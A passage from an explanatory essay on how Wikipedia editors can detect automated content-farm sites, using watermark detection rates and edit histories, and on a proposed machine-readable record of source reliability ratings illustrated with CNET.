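An organisation with access to OpenAI's detector could test the 200 articles a site publishes in one day. If no OpenAI model had written any of them, the detector would flag about two by mistake. If all 200 carried the watermark and were about 200 tokens long, it would flag about 160, or 34 if somebody had changed a quarter of the words in each. So the watermark can identify a site that relies on the model, even if it is nearly useless for checking a single edited article. If the detector flags only two or three articles, the site's owner may still be using a model without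 that watermark.

A Wikipedia article's edit history shows who added a citation. If the same account has cited the same site in 30 articles in a week, it may be promoting the site. If the cited statement was in Wikipedia before the site published its article, the site may have copied the statement from Wikipedia.

Even if all this evidence suggests that the site is automated, the cited statement may still be accurate, so the editor should look for an original report to cite instead. If the evidence is mixed, the decision depends on the statement. An editor might tag a football score and leave it in place while looking for a better source, but should immediately remove an accusation against a living person. Neither decision requires proof that AI wrote the site.

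### A shared record of ratings

The next editor who finds this site shouldn't have to assess it from scratch, and neither should a developer choosing training data or an editor of a smaller Wikipedia. Wikipedia's perennial sources list already contains much of what they need, but many of its dates and reasons are in sentences that a program can easily misread. A record for programs would need separate fields, shown here for the latest period in CNET's history.

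| Field | Entry for CNET |
|---|---|
| Web address and owners | cnet.com; Red Ventures from October 2020, Ziff Davis from August 2024 |
| Articles covered | Those published since November 2022 |
| Rating | Generally unreliable |
| Reasons | AI-generated articles with errors; pressure to favour advertisers |
| Evidence | Links to the faulty articles and their corrections, with archived copies |
| Decision | Date, discussion, number of participants and closing statement |
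| Rated by | English Wikipedia |
| Last reviewed | 2025 |

Records of ratings have to list the dates of the articles covered separately from the date of the decision, since CNET's rating also covers articles published before editors agreed on it. Ownership dates would help with cases like kotaku.com.au, where a content farm bought a real publication's old web address. Some ratings would also need a field for the section, subject or author they cover.

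Listing reasons separately would let people use the record for different purposes. The record should also distinguish a source nobody has discussed from one that editors discussed without agreeing.

Each community should be able to add its own rating to the same evidence. Old versions should remain available, so that anyone can see when a rating changed and undo a change made without discussion. The file could also include signed metadata, so that developers could confirm that a downloaded copy was genuine.

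If the record were published, the owners of content farms would also learn which addresses to abandon. Listing the evidence that connects an owner's sites would make moving to new addresses less useful, but the owner would also learn what to hide next time.

Volunteers would have to keep these records up to date, and they already struggle with the existing list. A program could fill in the links, dates and numbers of participants from the archived discussions. Editors would still have to write the reasons and decide which articles a rating covers.
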